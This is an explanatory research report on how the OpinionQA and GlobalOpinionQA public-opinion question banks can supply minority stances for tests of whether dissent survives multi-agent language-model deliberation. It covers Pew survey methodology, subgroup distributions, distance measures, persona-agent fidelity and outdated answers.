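# Public-Opinion Question Banks (OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA) as Sources of Minority Stances for Multi-Agent Deliberation Tests

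## What a test of minority survival needs from a survey

A public-opinion question bank holds survey questions, their answer options and the share of people who chose each option. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have built two such banks from professional polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, whose 1,498 questions come from the American Trends Panel, a recurring survey of US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions. Most come from the Global Attitudes Survey, which Pew conducts in many countries, and the rest come from the World Values Survey.

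OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA were built to study whose opinions a single model's answers resemble. Other researchers have since had several models discuss such questions, to see whether a position that few of them held at the start is still present at the end, which this report calls minority survival. The two banks look like a natural source of material for this test because they record real disagreement in known proportions, but how far they suffice depends on what the test requires.

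### Deliberation, aggregation and the missing answer key

In this research, an agent is a language model with its own instructions that exchanges messages with other models or with copies of itself. In multi-agent deliberation, each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasons, and replies over one or more rounds, during which it may change its answer. Aggregation turns many answers into one result. A majority vote is the crudest method. Others include writing a summary of everybody's views and training one model on the preferences of many people. A vote often follows a discussion, but agents can also vote without one.

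A stance is a position on a question that an agent can state and defend, and its simplest form is a selected survey option. A stance disappears in deliberation when its holders give it up or stop voicing it. Aggregation can also remove a stance that none of its holders have given up, because the procedure returns only one answer.

Flechtner points out in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) that most benchmarks for groups of agents consist of problems with checkable solutions. With an answer key, researchers can tell when a minority was right and should have prevailed. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents debated 1,754 questions from six public test sets, and the lone agent had the correct answer in 175 of the 686 debates that ended two against one (25.5%).

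Santurkar and colleagues note that subjective questions have no correct response toward which a developer could steer a model. Qian (2026), who ran debates on GlobalOpinionQA questions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, applies the point to discussion, where keeping a position does not make an agent right and changing it does not make the agent wrong. This is an advantage for a test of minority survival. A lone agent should abandon a wrong sum, but if it abandons its opposition to rent control after two rounds of polite disagreement, no answer key explains the change, and the cause must lie in the exchange or in the model itself. The model is a plausible cause, since Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that their agents' final stances remained anchored in the underlying model's leanings.

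Not every lost stance is a failure, because people also change their minds in good discussions. Flechtner compares agents with twelve citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to deliberate on policy. The average distance between participants' survey answers fell from 18.78 before the meetings to 17.57 after them. The political scientists Flechtner draws on look for meta-consensus rather than agreement. Meta-consensus is a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations bear on the options, and people can reach it while still disagreeing sharply about what to do. If no stance ever moved in a group of agents, the agents might simply be ignoring one another. The test therefore measures the rate at which stances survive, and judging whether that rate is too low requires a separate argument or a comparison with humans.

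### What the test maker has to obtain

The test maker starts with a contested question, and this is where a survey is most useful. Pollsters choose topics of public interest, and the answer distribution, the share of respondents who chose each option, shows at a glance whether people disagree. Santurkar and colleagues write it as

D_H(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q).

The distribution of group H's answers to question q is the weighted sum of F(h, q) over every respondent h in H, where F(h, q) marks the option h chose and the weights w_h sum to one. The weights correct for kinds of people the pollster reached too rarely or too often. A distribution with 95% on one option contains a minority but shows little controversy, whereas a 60 to 40 split clearly shows two camps.

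The test maker can use the same distribution to find a minority stance, one with fewer adherents than the leading stance. This is better than inventing a dissenting view, which may be one that nobody holds, in which case its disappearance would harm nobody.

Applying the same formula to a narrower H gives evidence of who holds the stance. A subgroup consists of respondents who share a recorded trait, such as an age band, a party or a religion. Anyone with respondent-level data (one row per person) can compute the distribution for any such group. OpinionQA covers 60 American groups, whereas the human answers in GlobalOpinionQA are averages within each country.

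The tester then has to give the stance to an agent, and a survey helps with only part of that. Agents that aren't assigned stances tend to disagree little. In Flechtner's comparison, groups of five agents began with an average distance of about 6.5 between their survey answers, roughly a third of the human figure, and groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5. One remedy is to assign the stance directly. Wan and colleagues gave each agent a "yes" or a "no" on the issue and part of the background facts, and human checkers found that the agents' replies matched the assigned stance 98% of the time. The other common remedy is the persona agent, a model instructed to answer as a member of a named group or as a described person. The survey supplies the group's name and its distribution of answers, but the model has to fill in the rest of the person, including the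 arguments.

Flechtner reports a pilot in which survey answers produced agents who disagreed. The pilot sorted the answers of real assembly members into five clusters per topic, turned each cluster into a written profile of values, and gave each agent one profile. Initial distance rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the discussions did not become more human. Human participants had drawn closer on the considerations (by 0.077 on the study's agreement measure) and more so on the policies they preferred (0.104). The agents drew closer on considerations by 0.066, but their agreement on policies did not change reliably. The pilot is small, with 60 deliberations on three topics, but it suggests that a faithful starting position does not guarantee faithful behaviour afterwards.

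Finally, the test needs to measure each agent's stance before and after discussion. The survey supplies the question wording and answer options, which the test maker can put to each agent twice, but its human data only show what people told a pollster, not what they would have said after arguing with four strangers. Answers can also vary when the same questions are repeated. For that reason, a third of the 1,980 runs in Flechtner's main data contain no discussion. The agents fill in the questionnaire twice in a row, and the change between their answers serves as the baseline. Without this control, a test maker who finds that some dissenters switched sides cannot tell how many would have switched without discussion.

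### Three meanings of "minority"

The word "minority" can refer to an answer that few people in the population chose, to the most common answer in a dissenting subgroup (one whose most common answer differs from the whole population's), or to an answer that few agents in the deliberation hold. An invented survey on whether a city should cap rents shows how an answer can be a minority in one sense but not in another.

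| | Share of residents | Support a cap | Oppose a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 75% | 30% | 70% |
| Tenants | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| All residents | 100% | 40% | 60% |

Support for the cap is the minority stance in the population, at 40%. It is also the leading answer among tenants, a dissenting subgroup. With only two options, a dissenting subgroup must prefer the answer that the population as a whole does not. But most supporters are homeowners. Out of 1,000 residents, 400 support the cap, and 225 of those are homeowners. A test maker who wants a typical supporter and writes "tenant" into the agent's instructions has therefore picked from the smaller group of supporters.

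If a test uses five persona agents, four tenants and one homeowner, and each starts from the leading answer of its subgroup, four agents support the cap and one opposes it. Opposition is then the minority stance among the agents, even though 60% of residents share it.

Adding a third answer option separates all three meanings. If 10% of each subgroup would rather let each district decide, and support and opposition each fall five points in every row, the population is 35% in support, 55% opposed and 10% for letting the districts decide. The rarest answer in the population is then to let the districts decide, while the leading answer among tenants is still support and the lone homeowner in the room still opposes.

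Whether a test maker should define a minority by its share of the group or of the wider population depends on the test's purpose. Pressure to conform arises within the group. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a study of conformity among language-model agents, reports that this pressure varies with the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) sorts its five-agent groups by their initial split, and treats a lone dissenter (four against one) separately from a close call (three against two). The initial split doesn't show whether the outnumbered view is rare in the wider population. If the concern is that tenants go unheard in the city, the room with four tenants tests the wrong thing, even if it measures conformity well.

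People who feel they are in a minority are often not the people whose opinions are unusual. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and asked each writer whether most Americans would see the matter differently. It also used an algorithm to pick out opinions with unusual content. The two groups overlapped by less than 10% on either topic. A multiple-choice answer doesn't record whether respondents feel outnumbered or have unusual reasons for their choice.

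### Where a minority stance can survive

After the discussion, the minority stance may persist in the agents' private answers, in the group answer or in the reported reasons, and a result for one is little evidence about the others.

A private answer is one that an agent gives outside the discussion, before or after it, and it may differ from what the agent writes to the others. Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, where a person only says they agree with the group, from private acceptance, where the person comes to agree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to agents in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. In each round, they ask every agent the question in a separate query and assure it that nobody will see the reply. An agent withholds dissent when its private answer differs from the visible majority's but it states the majority's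 answer anyway. It internalises when its private answer and its statement both change to the majority's.

These two behaviours feed a small model of when a correct minority can win over a group. Let c be the rate of withholding, a the rate of internalisation, and γ the rate at which agents who meet dissent move to the right answer, minus the rate at which they move away from it. Starting from a group that is almost entirely wrong, the correct minority grows only if c stays below

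c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, so a group whose members suppress more than 55% of their chances to dissent will stay wrong. If nobody internalises the majority's answer, a is zero and the threshold rises to 1, so silence alone does not keep the group wrong. The model needs an answer key, because γ has no meaning without one. But the counts behind c and a can also be made on an opinion question, where they distinguish members who withhold a stance they still hold from members who have replaced it with the majority's answer, even though the two look identical in a transcript.

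Agents' public statements and private answers can also diverge in the opposite direction. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) placed three agents instructed to repeat a false answer among seven ordinary ones. After hearing the falsehood, the ordinary agents endorsed it in 19.7% of their turns but gave it as their private answer in 51.6%. The minority position had spread further than the chat showed. A planted falsehood on a factual question is very different from honest disagreement about rents, so the gap may not be the same size there, but the reason for asking agents in private still applies.

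The group answer is the single answer a group reports after discussion or voting. Under majority rule, an outnumbered stance can become the group answer only if enough agents switch to it first. In Baltaji and colleagues' experiments, an agent acting as chat manager summarises the discussion and states the group's opinion, and then every agent answers again alone. Some agents privately keep an answer that differs from the group's, while others switch to an answer that is neither their original one nor the group's.

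A group can also settle on one answer while recording the case against it, as some designers want. *EJAI* (2026), a system for public disputes over data centres, has two personas argue from the same evidence and sets out their exchange in a matrix, on the view that disagreement over values should be recorded. *KITA AI* (2026), a system for policy deliberation, treats a failure to converge as a result worth reporting.

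Ordinary discussions lose much of this material. Wan and colleagues broke the background of each issue into short checkable statements, marked those whose omission could change a reader's judgement, distributed them among the agents, and looked for them in the agents' messages after three rounds. Between 21.7% and 72.7% of the important statements were missing from the whole group's output, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were important, so the exact share is uncertain. The study tracked facts rather than reasons, but an argument seldom survives once the facts it rests on are lost.

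Summaries show a milder version of the problem. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions whose writers felt outnumbered scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Randomly chosen opinions, used as a control for the unusual ones, differed from the rest by at most 0.002. This kind of comparison requires opinions in people's own words, which a multiple-choice bank doesn't contain.

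## OpinionQA and its American subgroups

OpinionQA links the options people selected to some facts about those people, but it doesn't include their reasons. Santurkar and colleagues assembled it from 15 surveys, which Pew calls waves, that members of its American Trends Panel answered between April 2017 and July 2021. Each wave supplied between 67 and 139 questions, and most have one main theme, such as guns, race, privacy or economic inequality. The smallest wave, a December 2018 survey about the United States in 2050, had 2,524 respondents, and the largest, a July 2021 survey of political views, had 10,221.

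### From Pew's panel to the question bank

The panel is a group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, nobody can volunteer for it. Pew found the first members by dialling random landline and mobile numbers, and in 2018 it switched to writing to a random sample of home addresses from the US Postal Service's list. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes a first survey and then receives an invitation to join. The respondents in OpinionQA's three oldest waves, all from 2017, are therefore people Pew recruited by phone. All 15 waves ran online, and Pew lent tablets and data plans to households without internet. Pew often invites only part of the panel to a survey, so some waves have about 2,500 respondents and others several times as many.

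People who join panels differ from people who don't, so Pew weights their answers. Each member starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of selection. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) lists the targets for an August 2026 survey, which include age by gender, race by education, party by age, religious affiliation and the 2024 presidential vote. Pew also trims weights below the 1st percentile and above the 99th.

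These corrections have to compensate for heavy nonresponse. Of the panel members invited to the August 2026 survey, 92% completed it, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%. Weighting can restore the right proportion of young Republicans, but it can't show whether people who joined the panel think like those who declined.

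Santurkar and colleagues changed Pew's questions as little as they could. Because a model is given each question alone, they rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. They fixed formatting problems such as stray symbols and words in capitals. They also split lists into separate questions. For example, Pew asked how much each of several things, such as money and exercise, affects a person's happiness, and OpinionQA has a complete question for each item.

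OpinionQA splits lists of items into separate questions, so many of its 1,498 questions are near-copies of one another, and a test maker's random draw may contain several versions of the same dispute. Pew's respondents also saw the items together, and Pew warns that earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones, so an agent that reads one item alone isn't in quite the same position.

Many OpinionQA questions ask about the respondent's life and offer nothing to deliberate about. One item from the guns survey asks how many of the guns at home are loaded, and others ask how often people worry about debt or whether they would call themselves physically strong. Coverage of familiar controversies is uneven. OpinionQA groups its questions into 23 broad and 40 narrower topics, with some questions under several topics. These include 155 questions on gender attitudes and 73 on guns, but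 only four on abortion and four on the justice system.

### How far a group stands from the population

For a demographic group G, the answer distribution is the weighted sum introduced earlier, taken over the members of G alone:

D_G(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q), for h in G.

Within the group, the weights again sum to one. Suppose a group has four members with weights of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. After rescaling, the members count for 12.5%, 25%, 25% and 37.5% of the group. If only the last member opposes a policy, the distribution shows 37.5% opposition, even though one member in four opposes it.

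To compare two distributions, Santurkar and colleagues use the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD), which is the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other. They number the options in order, and moving some respondents from one option to another costs their share times the number of steps. People who refused to answer stay out of the calculation. The alignment score for a set of questions Q is then

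A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)],

where the sum runs over the questions q in Q, and N is the number of options. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they are as far apart as the options allow.

Invented figures for a four-option question make the role of the order clear.

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Score against population |
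|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | |
| Teachers | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Nurses | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.7 |

To match the teachers' distribution, 30% of the population must move one step, so the distance is 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3. To match the nurses' distribution, the same 30% must move three steps, so the distance is 0.9. A measure that ignored the order of the options would put both groups equally far from the population.

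Nurses are a much better choice than teachers for a test of minority survival because they oppose the policy by 60 to 40. Teachers are also a dissenting subgroup, but 70% of them support the policy, the same share as in the population, so an agent that spoke for them would defend a milder version of the majority's view.

The score alone can't identify dissenting subgroups, however, because it doesn't depend on which answer leads. A test maker has to look at the distributions themselves. If a population splits 51 to 49 on a yes-or-no question and a subgroup splits 49 to 51, the score is 0.98, even though the subgroup favors the other answer. The score is only 0.6 when the population splits 55 to 45 and the subgroup splits 95 to 5, although both favor the same answer.

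Options such as "neither good nor bad" don't fit neatly on the scale. When such an option is listed last, Santurkar and colleagues give it the average of the other values, so it gets 1.5 if the others are 1 and 2. This places someone who rejects both answers halfway between them, which may describe that person's stance poorly.

### Twelve traits and the groups they define

OpinionQA uses 12 traits to divide respondents into groups.

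| Trait | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Northeast, Midwest, South, West | 4 |
| Sex | Male, female | 2 |
| Age | 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65 and over | 4 |
| Education | Less than high school, high school, some college, associate's degree, college degree, postgraduate | 6 |
| Race | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, other | 5 |
| US citizen | Yes, no | 2 |
| Marital status | Married, living with a partner, divorced, separated, widowed, never married | 6 |
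| Religion | Protestant, Roman Catholic, Mormon, Orthodox, Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu, atheist, agnostic, other, nothing in particular | 12 |
| Religious attendance | More than weekly, weekly, once or twice a month, a few times a year, seldom, never | 6 |
| Party | Republican, Democrat, independent, something else | 4 |
| Family income | Bands divided at $30,000, $50,000, $75,000 and $100,000 | 5 |
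| Ideology | Very conservative, conservative, moderate, liberal, very liberal | 5 |

The numbers add up to 61, although Santurkar and colleagues refer to 60 groups throughout. Their results have a row for every group except people living with a partner, which probably explains the difference.

The groups overlap because the same respondents are classified by every trait, including region, religion and party. If a test's agents are a Southerner, a Protestant and a Republican, all three may represent the same kind of voter.

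Percentages for one-trait groups also give very little information about combinations of traits. In a hypothetical survey, 30% of 400 Republicans and 60% of 100 people under 30 support a policy, and 40 people belong to both groups. With those same percentages, support among the 40 could be zero, if the supporters are 60 other young people and 120 older Republicans. It could also be 100%, if the other supporters are 20 young people and 80 older Republicans. A test maker who writes "young Republican" into an agent's instructions is therefore only guessing at the stance if they take it from either percentage.

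If 40% of Republicans reject their party's leading answer, the group's distribution records that share, but it doesn't show whether those people are young, poor or secular, or whether they also reject the party's leading answer on the next question. A test that represents each group with one agent holding the group's leading answer leaves out the 40%. Models can also lose this disagreement on their own. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but not the range of opinion within those groups.

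Respondent-level data removes many of these limits. For each anonymous respondent, Pew releases an identification number, demographic details, answers and a weight, as Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) describe in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. A test maker can therefore define G by two traits and compute the distribution for young Republicans directly, though each added trait leaves fewer people to count. The test maker can also start from everyone who chose the minority option and examine their demographics. In the earlier rent-cap example, this would have shown that most supporters were homeowners.

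The rows also keep each person's answers together. *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations* (2025) makes use of this with 500 respondents to the July 2021 survey. An agent's prompt contains several questions with real respondents' answers and an instruction to answer a new question as the person who gave those answers. The prompt leaves out the respondents' demographic details, which are used only for analysis. This method is attractive for a deliberation test because the dissenter comes with a pattern of other opinions, so the model has less to invent, although it must still supply the reasons.

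Very narrow combinations of characteristics remain risky. Pew Research Center leaves postcodes out of its public files and uses statistical techniques to make people with rare characteristics harder to identify. It refers readers to an explanation of data swapping, so the recorded details of the rarest respondents may not be entirely accurate.

### The 500 questions on which groups disagree

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether models could imitate particular groups, using 500 questions they selected because 22 of the groups frequently disagreed on them. Suh and colleagues describe these as questions with large Wasserstein distances between the groups' answers. These questions are a natural starting point for a test maker looking for dissenting stances, since the selection has already removed most of the questions that all groups answer similarly. Some later work, including that of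 Suh and colleagues, uses "OpinionQA" to mean only these 500 questions.

The selection also shows where American groups differed most. The following table gives Suh and colleagues' count of the selected questions and the original number of questions for eight of the waves.

| Theme of the wave | Questions in OpinionQA | Questions in the subset | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 78 | 44 | 56% |
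| Global attitudes | 104 | 56 | 54% |
| Gender and leadership | 139 | 68 | 49% |
| Race | 114 | 51 | 45% |
| Economic inequality | 116 | 50 | 43% |
| Trust in science | 129 | 26 | 20% |
| Misinformation | 95 | 13 | 14% |
| Automation and driverless vehicles | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Questions about guns were about four times as likely to be in the subset as questions about misinformation. The subset has no questions from the automation wave, which suggests that in 2017 the 22 groups gave fairly similar answers about driverless cars and hiring by computer.

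The choice of groups affected which questions were selected. The 22 groups come from eight traits (region, education, sex, race, income, party, ideology and religion), and none is defined by age, marital status, citizenship or religious attendance. The selection could therefore easily have missed a question that divides people mainly by age. The full set of 1,498 questions is a safer source for testing whether young people's views survive.

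Small groups create the opposite problem. Their answers can differ from everyone else's by chance, and a search for the largest distances will pick up some of these differences. The 22 groups include Muslims, who by Suh and colleagues' figures were 0.7% of the February 2021 wave, or about 18 of its 2,596 respondents.

Even a large and genuine distance doesn't guarantee a dissenting subgroup, as the 95 to 5 example showed. The test maker should therefore apply a second filter to the subset, keeping only the questions on which a reasonably large subgroup has a different leading answer, preferably on the other side of the scale.

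Santurkar and colleagues warn that developers should treat OpinionQA as a probe and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched the American public perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices, and one that could imitate any group on request might deepen polarisation and echo chambers. The warning also applies to deliberation. Agents trained to keep their stances on these questions whatever they heard would have a perfect survival rate but would no longer be deliberating.

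### American answers from 2017 to 2021

Every respondent lived in the United States, so even the wave on global attitudes records only what Americans think about the rest of the world. A stance that is rare in OpinionQA may be common in another country, but this can't be determined from the data. Santurkar and colleagues add that the panel has had problems with social desirability bias, where respondents give answers that make them look good. This bias is a particular concern when looking for minority stances, because people may hide opinions they expect others to condemn.

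The answers are also five to nine years old, and some of the questions' wording is out of date. One question begins "Since President Trump was elected", which meant the 2016 election to the people who answered it, but a model today could interpret it as the 2024 election. Another question describes 2050 as 30 years away.

Pew repeats some questions, so readers can see how far opinion has moved. In January 2019, it asked panel members how much confidence they had in various groups to act in the best interests of the public. OpinionQA includes the question about the military, and very probably the one about elected officials, because Pew asked it on the same dates with the same wording. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results for elected officials in January 2019 and October 2025.

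| Confidence in elected officials | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | None at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 4% | 32% | 50% | 14% |
| October 2025 | 3% | 25% | 52% | 20% |

The minority with at least a fair amount of confidence shrank from 36% to 28%. The leading answer stayed the same, and the Wasserstein score between the two distributions is 0.95, so a test maker who looked only at these would hardly notice that the minority had shrunk by more than a fifth. In between, the minority fell to 24% by late 2021 and rose to 33% in October 2024, so a test maker could not have estimated the 2025 figure by extending a line through the earlier ones.

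The minority of Americans who distrust scientists has grown. Yeager reported in *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows* that 86% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in January 2019. By October 2025 the figure was 77%, according to Pew Research Center, with Democrats at 90% and Republicans at 65%. The rest of the public, including the few who gave no answer, grew from 14% to 23%. An agent that doubts scientists still holds a minority view, but it now represents many more people than OpinionQA would suggest.

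Other opinions have barely changed. In February 2021, when Pew ran the global attitudes wave, 80% of Americans thought it was good for US colleges and universities to accept international students. Pew Research Center (2025) found 79% in September 2025. An answer's age is a poor guide to how inaccurate it has become, so each question needs to be checked separately.

Such a check requires the same wording in the same setting. In September 2025, Pew Research Center asked half of its sample OpinionQA's question about limiting Chinese students and asked the other half about students from several countries, including China. Pew reports that half of Americans support limiting the number of Chinese students, but that figure comes from the questions about several countries. A difference from the 2021 answers could therefore reflect the changed question as well as a change in opinion.

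Test makers who want newer questions can use SubPOP, which Suh and colleagues built to train models to predict how groups answer surveys. It has 3,229 questions from 53 Pew waves numbered between 61 and 132, all of them outside OpinionQA, and another 133 from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs. Of the 53 Pew waves, 32 come after wave 92, the last in OpinionQA. These later waves include two surveys that cover AI and human enhancement, and the American part of Pew's 2023 Global Attitudes Survey.

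SubPOP shares some of the older set's gaps. It uses the same 22 one-trait groups, so it too lacks age bands, and it leaves combinations of traits and changes of opinion over time to future work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reworded questions so that each made sense alone. The edits were meant to be minimal, but respondents answered Pew's original wording, so a test maker would do well to restore it. SubPOP stops at wave 132, the latest wave whose data Pew had released by January 2025, and Pew was fielding wave 198 in August 2026.

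### Turning a subgroup into an agent

A subgroup can take part in a discussion only through an agent, whose answers may not resemble the subgroup's. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of instructing a model to answer as a member of a group. The first showed the model Pew's own question about a trait with the group's answer already selected, the second described the trait in a line of autobiography, and the third told the model to pretend to be a member of the group. They then used whichever worked best on each question. Most of the nine models moved somewhat closer to the group's answers, but they still matched some groups better than others, by much the same margins as before.

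Newer models have a different weakness in that they misjudge how much groups differ. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three pairs of models on 59 questions from the 2019 wave on economic inequality. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a post-trained version, trained further to behave as an assistant. The models answered in their own words as members of six groups, such as Democrats or the very conservative, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's options. The post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice their real size. The base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size, but more accurately reproduced which groups were close together and which were far apart.

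This matters because the agents in deliberation experiments are usually post-trained. If two groups differ by 20 points, an exaggeration of this size would widen the gap to about 40, and the test would measure what happens to a caricature of the dissenting view. The models in the study were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and it is not known whether the largest ones behave the same way, because companies don't release their base versions. The survey's age adds further uncertainty. People answered in 2019, while the models learned from text written up to 2024 or 2025, so a persona may express the opinions of either period or a blend of the two.

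Personas can even reverse the order of the groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares the answers of Korean personas before a discussion with those of a human survey. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, the personas showed the same order in 49, the opposite order in 51 and a tie in ten. On average, their answers were 29 percentage points away from those of the corresponding human group. A test maker who relied on such personas to supply the dissent would often have assigned it to the wrong group. Asking each agent for its private answer before the discussion, and comparing the results with D_G(q), would reveal the error before the discussion began.

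A limited search of papers from 2025 onward found no experiment in which agents representing OpinionQA's subgroups deliberate with one another, though one may exist. The closest work found was Modular Pluralism, a method that combines views without discussion and that Suh and colleagues compared with their own. It trains several models on texts from different communities and has each comment on a question, then uses another model to combine the comments into one distribution of answers. On OpinionQA, it missed a group's leading answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a model that received only a description of the group. But it was worse at keeping the other answers in proportion, and its distributions were further from the human ones (an average Wasserstein distance of 0.285) than a uniform distribution was (0.178). Suh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the combining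 model's tendency to put most of its probability on a few options.

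## GlobalOpinionQA and its country averages

GlobalOpinionQA stores answers to the same question from several countries, so a test maker can check whether an opinion rare among Americans is common elsewhere. But it keeps only one answer distribution per country, which shows how many people there dissent but not who they are.

### Two surveys in one file

Durmus and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, took 2,203 of GlobalOpinionQA's 2,556 questions from the Global Attitudes Survey and the other 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which has studied people's beliefs and values since 1981. They chose these surveys because social scientists had designed them rigorously, people around the world had answered them, and their multiple-choice answers are easy to compare with a model's. They had a language model sort the questions by topic, and most fell under politics and policy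 or regions and countries.

For each survey, Pew's staff choose the questions and countries, then hire local firms to do the interviews. The World Values Survey translates one master English questionnaire for each country, so its questions tend to have answers from dozens of countries, whereas Pew may have asked a question in only one. The World Values Survey also requires interviews with at least 1,200 people aged 18 and over in each country.

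*Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lists the file's four columns: the question, the answer options, the survey it came from, and a list of percentages for each country. No column gives the respondents' age, sex, party or religion, the survey year, or the number of people who answered.

### The country distribution and the similarity score

For each country c and question q, Durmus and colleagues define the share of people who chose option o as

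P_c(o|q) = n(o, c|q) / n(c|q),

where n(c|q) is the number of respondents in the country who answered the question and n(o, c|q) is the number who chose that option.

The GlobalOpinionQA formula, unlike the one for OpinionQA, has no weights. The published figures may still be weighted, because they look like rescaled percentages rather than shares calculated from raw counts. On one question, Germany's shares are 0.1313, 0.3030, 0.5253 and 0.0404, which are 13, 30, 52 and 4 divided by 99. The compilers probably started from whole percentages in Pew's tables, and pollsters normally weight such percentages before publishing them.

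To compare a model m with a country, Durmus and colleagues average a similarity score over n questions:

S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ [1 − JSD(P_m(q), P_c(q))].

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions P and R, it first takes their average, M(o) = (P(o) + R(o))/2, and then measures how far each is from that average:

JSD(P, R) = √[½ Σ P(o) log₂(P(o)/M(o)) + ½ Σ R(o) log₂(R(o)/M(o))].

Both sums run over the options. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Each term compares the two shares for a single option, so reordering the options the same way in both distributions doesn't change the result. The distance therefore doesn't reflect that "somewhat support" is closer to "strongly support" than to "strongly oppose".

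The table shows the effect for three invented countries. Its last two columns compare each country with country A, first on this score and then on the Wasserstein score used for OpinionQA.

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Jensen-Shannon score | Wasserstein score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | | |
| Country B | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.78 | 0.93 |
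| Country C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Countries A and B both support the policy by 60 to 40, and country C opposes it by the same margin, yet the Jensen-Shannon score puts B and C equally far from A. The same problem arises when comparing agents before and after a discussion, because the score can change by the same amount whether opponents soften from "strongly" to "somewhat" opposed or become strong supporters.

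*Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which presents a method for adapting models to group preferences, uses the same distance on the grounds that the options generally have no order and the file stores no numerical values for them. The file does lack these values, but many of its questions use ordered scales, such as "very big problem" to "not a problem at all".

However, someone has to order the options by hand, because the file doesn't always list them in order. A question about Germany's influence in the European Union lists "too much", "too little" and "about the right amount", so a Wasserstein calculation that followed the list would put "too little" in the middle. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the total variation distance for the rest. The total variation distance is the share of answers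 that would have to change for two distributions to match, regardless of which option they moved to.

### Democracy or a strong economy

One Pew question asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. Durmus and colleagues report the percentage who chose the economy in each of three countries, and readers can subtract it from 100 to get the remaining share.

| | A strong economy | Any other answer |
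|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Russia | 83.08% | 16.92% |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 51.33% |

Putting the economy first is a minority stance in the United States and the majority stance in Russia. In Turkey, the result is too close to call. The economy trails democracy there only if fewer than about 2.7% of respondents gave some other answer, such as "don't know". Sampling error could also reverse the order, since a simple random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

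In a test with one agent from each country, each starting from its country's leading answer, the American agent chooses democracy and the Russian agent chooses the economy. The Turkish agent's answer then decides which of the other two is the lone dissenter, and Turkey's near tie makes that answer almost arbitrary. The test maker could run the discussion once with each Turkish answer, or replace Turkey with a country that has a clear leading answer.

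Whether a stance is a minority one also depends on the population chosen. If the three countries are weighted equally, an average of 57.65% put the economy first, so an American who does so is in the minority at home but in the majority across the three countries.

Without assigned stances, this disagreement might not appear. The model that Durmus and colleagues studied gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, although about four in ten Americans chose it. A group of agents built from that model would almost always start in agreement.

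### Who the dissenters are

Very different patterns of opinion within a country can produce the same average. If half of American adults are men and half are women, the 41.2% who put the economy first could be 41.2% of each sex, or 62.4% of men and 20% of women. Men would be a dissenting subgroup only in the second case, and GlobalOpinionQA's data can't show which case is true.

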